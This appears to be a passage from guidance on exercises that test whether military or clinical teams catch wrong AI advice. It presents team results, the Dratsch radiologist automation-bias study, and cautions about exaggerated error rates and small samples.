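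| Team | Good advice rejected (of 12) | Bad advice followed (of 8) | Right at the end (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 34 |
| B | 2 | 7 | 35 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 39 |

Teams A and B finish with almost the same total, slightly below the 36 they would have reached by always following the tool, but they need different help. Team A should see more of the tool's record so that it learns when the tool is likely to be right. Team B needs practice at checking, and perhaps more time. Neither a single accuracy score nor a questionnaire about trust would have shown this difference.

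Tests of whether staff catch wrong AI advice should include senior officers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not remove it. A staff exercise could also begin with a run of correct advice, to find out whether early success makes a team careless.

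If the real tool is much more accurate than the planted one, the exercise could teach people to reject good advice when they go back to work. A tool that is wrong once in 200 outputs would usually make no mistakes in 48 questions, so the organisers have to exaggerate its failures. They should tell the teams the real error rate afterwards.

One team's results are also too few to judge that team by. A team that follows bad advice in two of eight chances could have a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 65 per cent. The organisers would need to combine results from many teams to tell whether one kind of training was better than another, and commanders should not put a single team's score in anyone's evaluation report.
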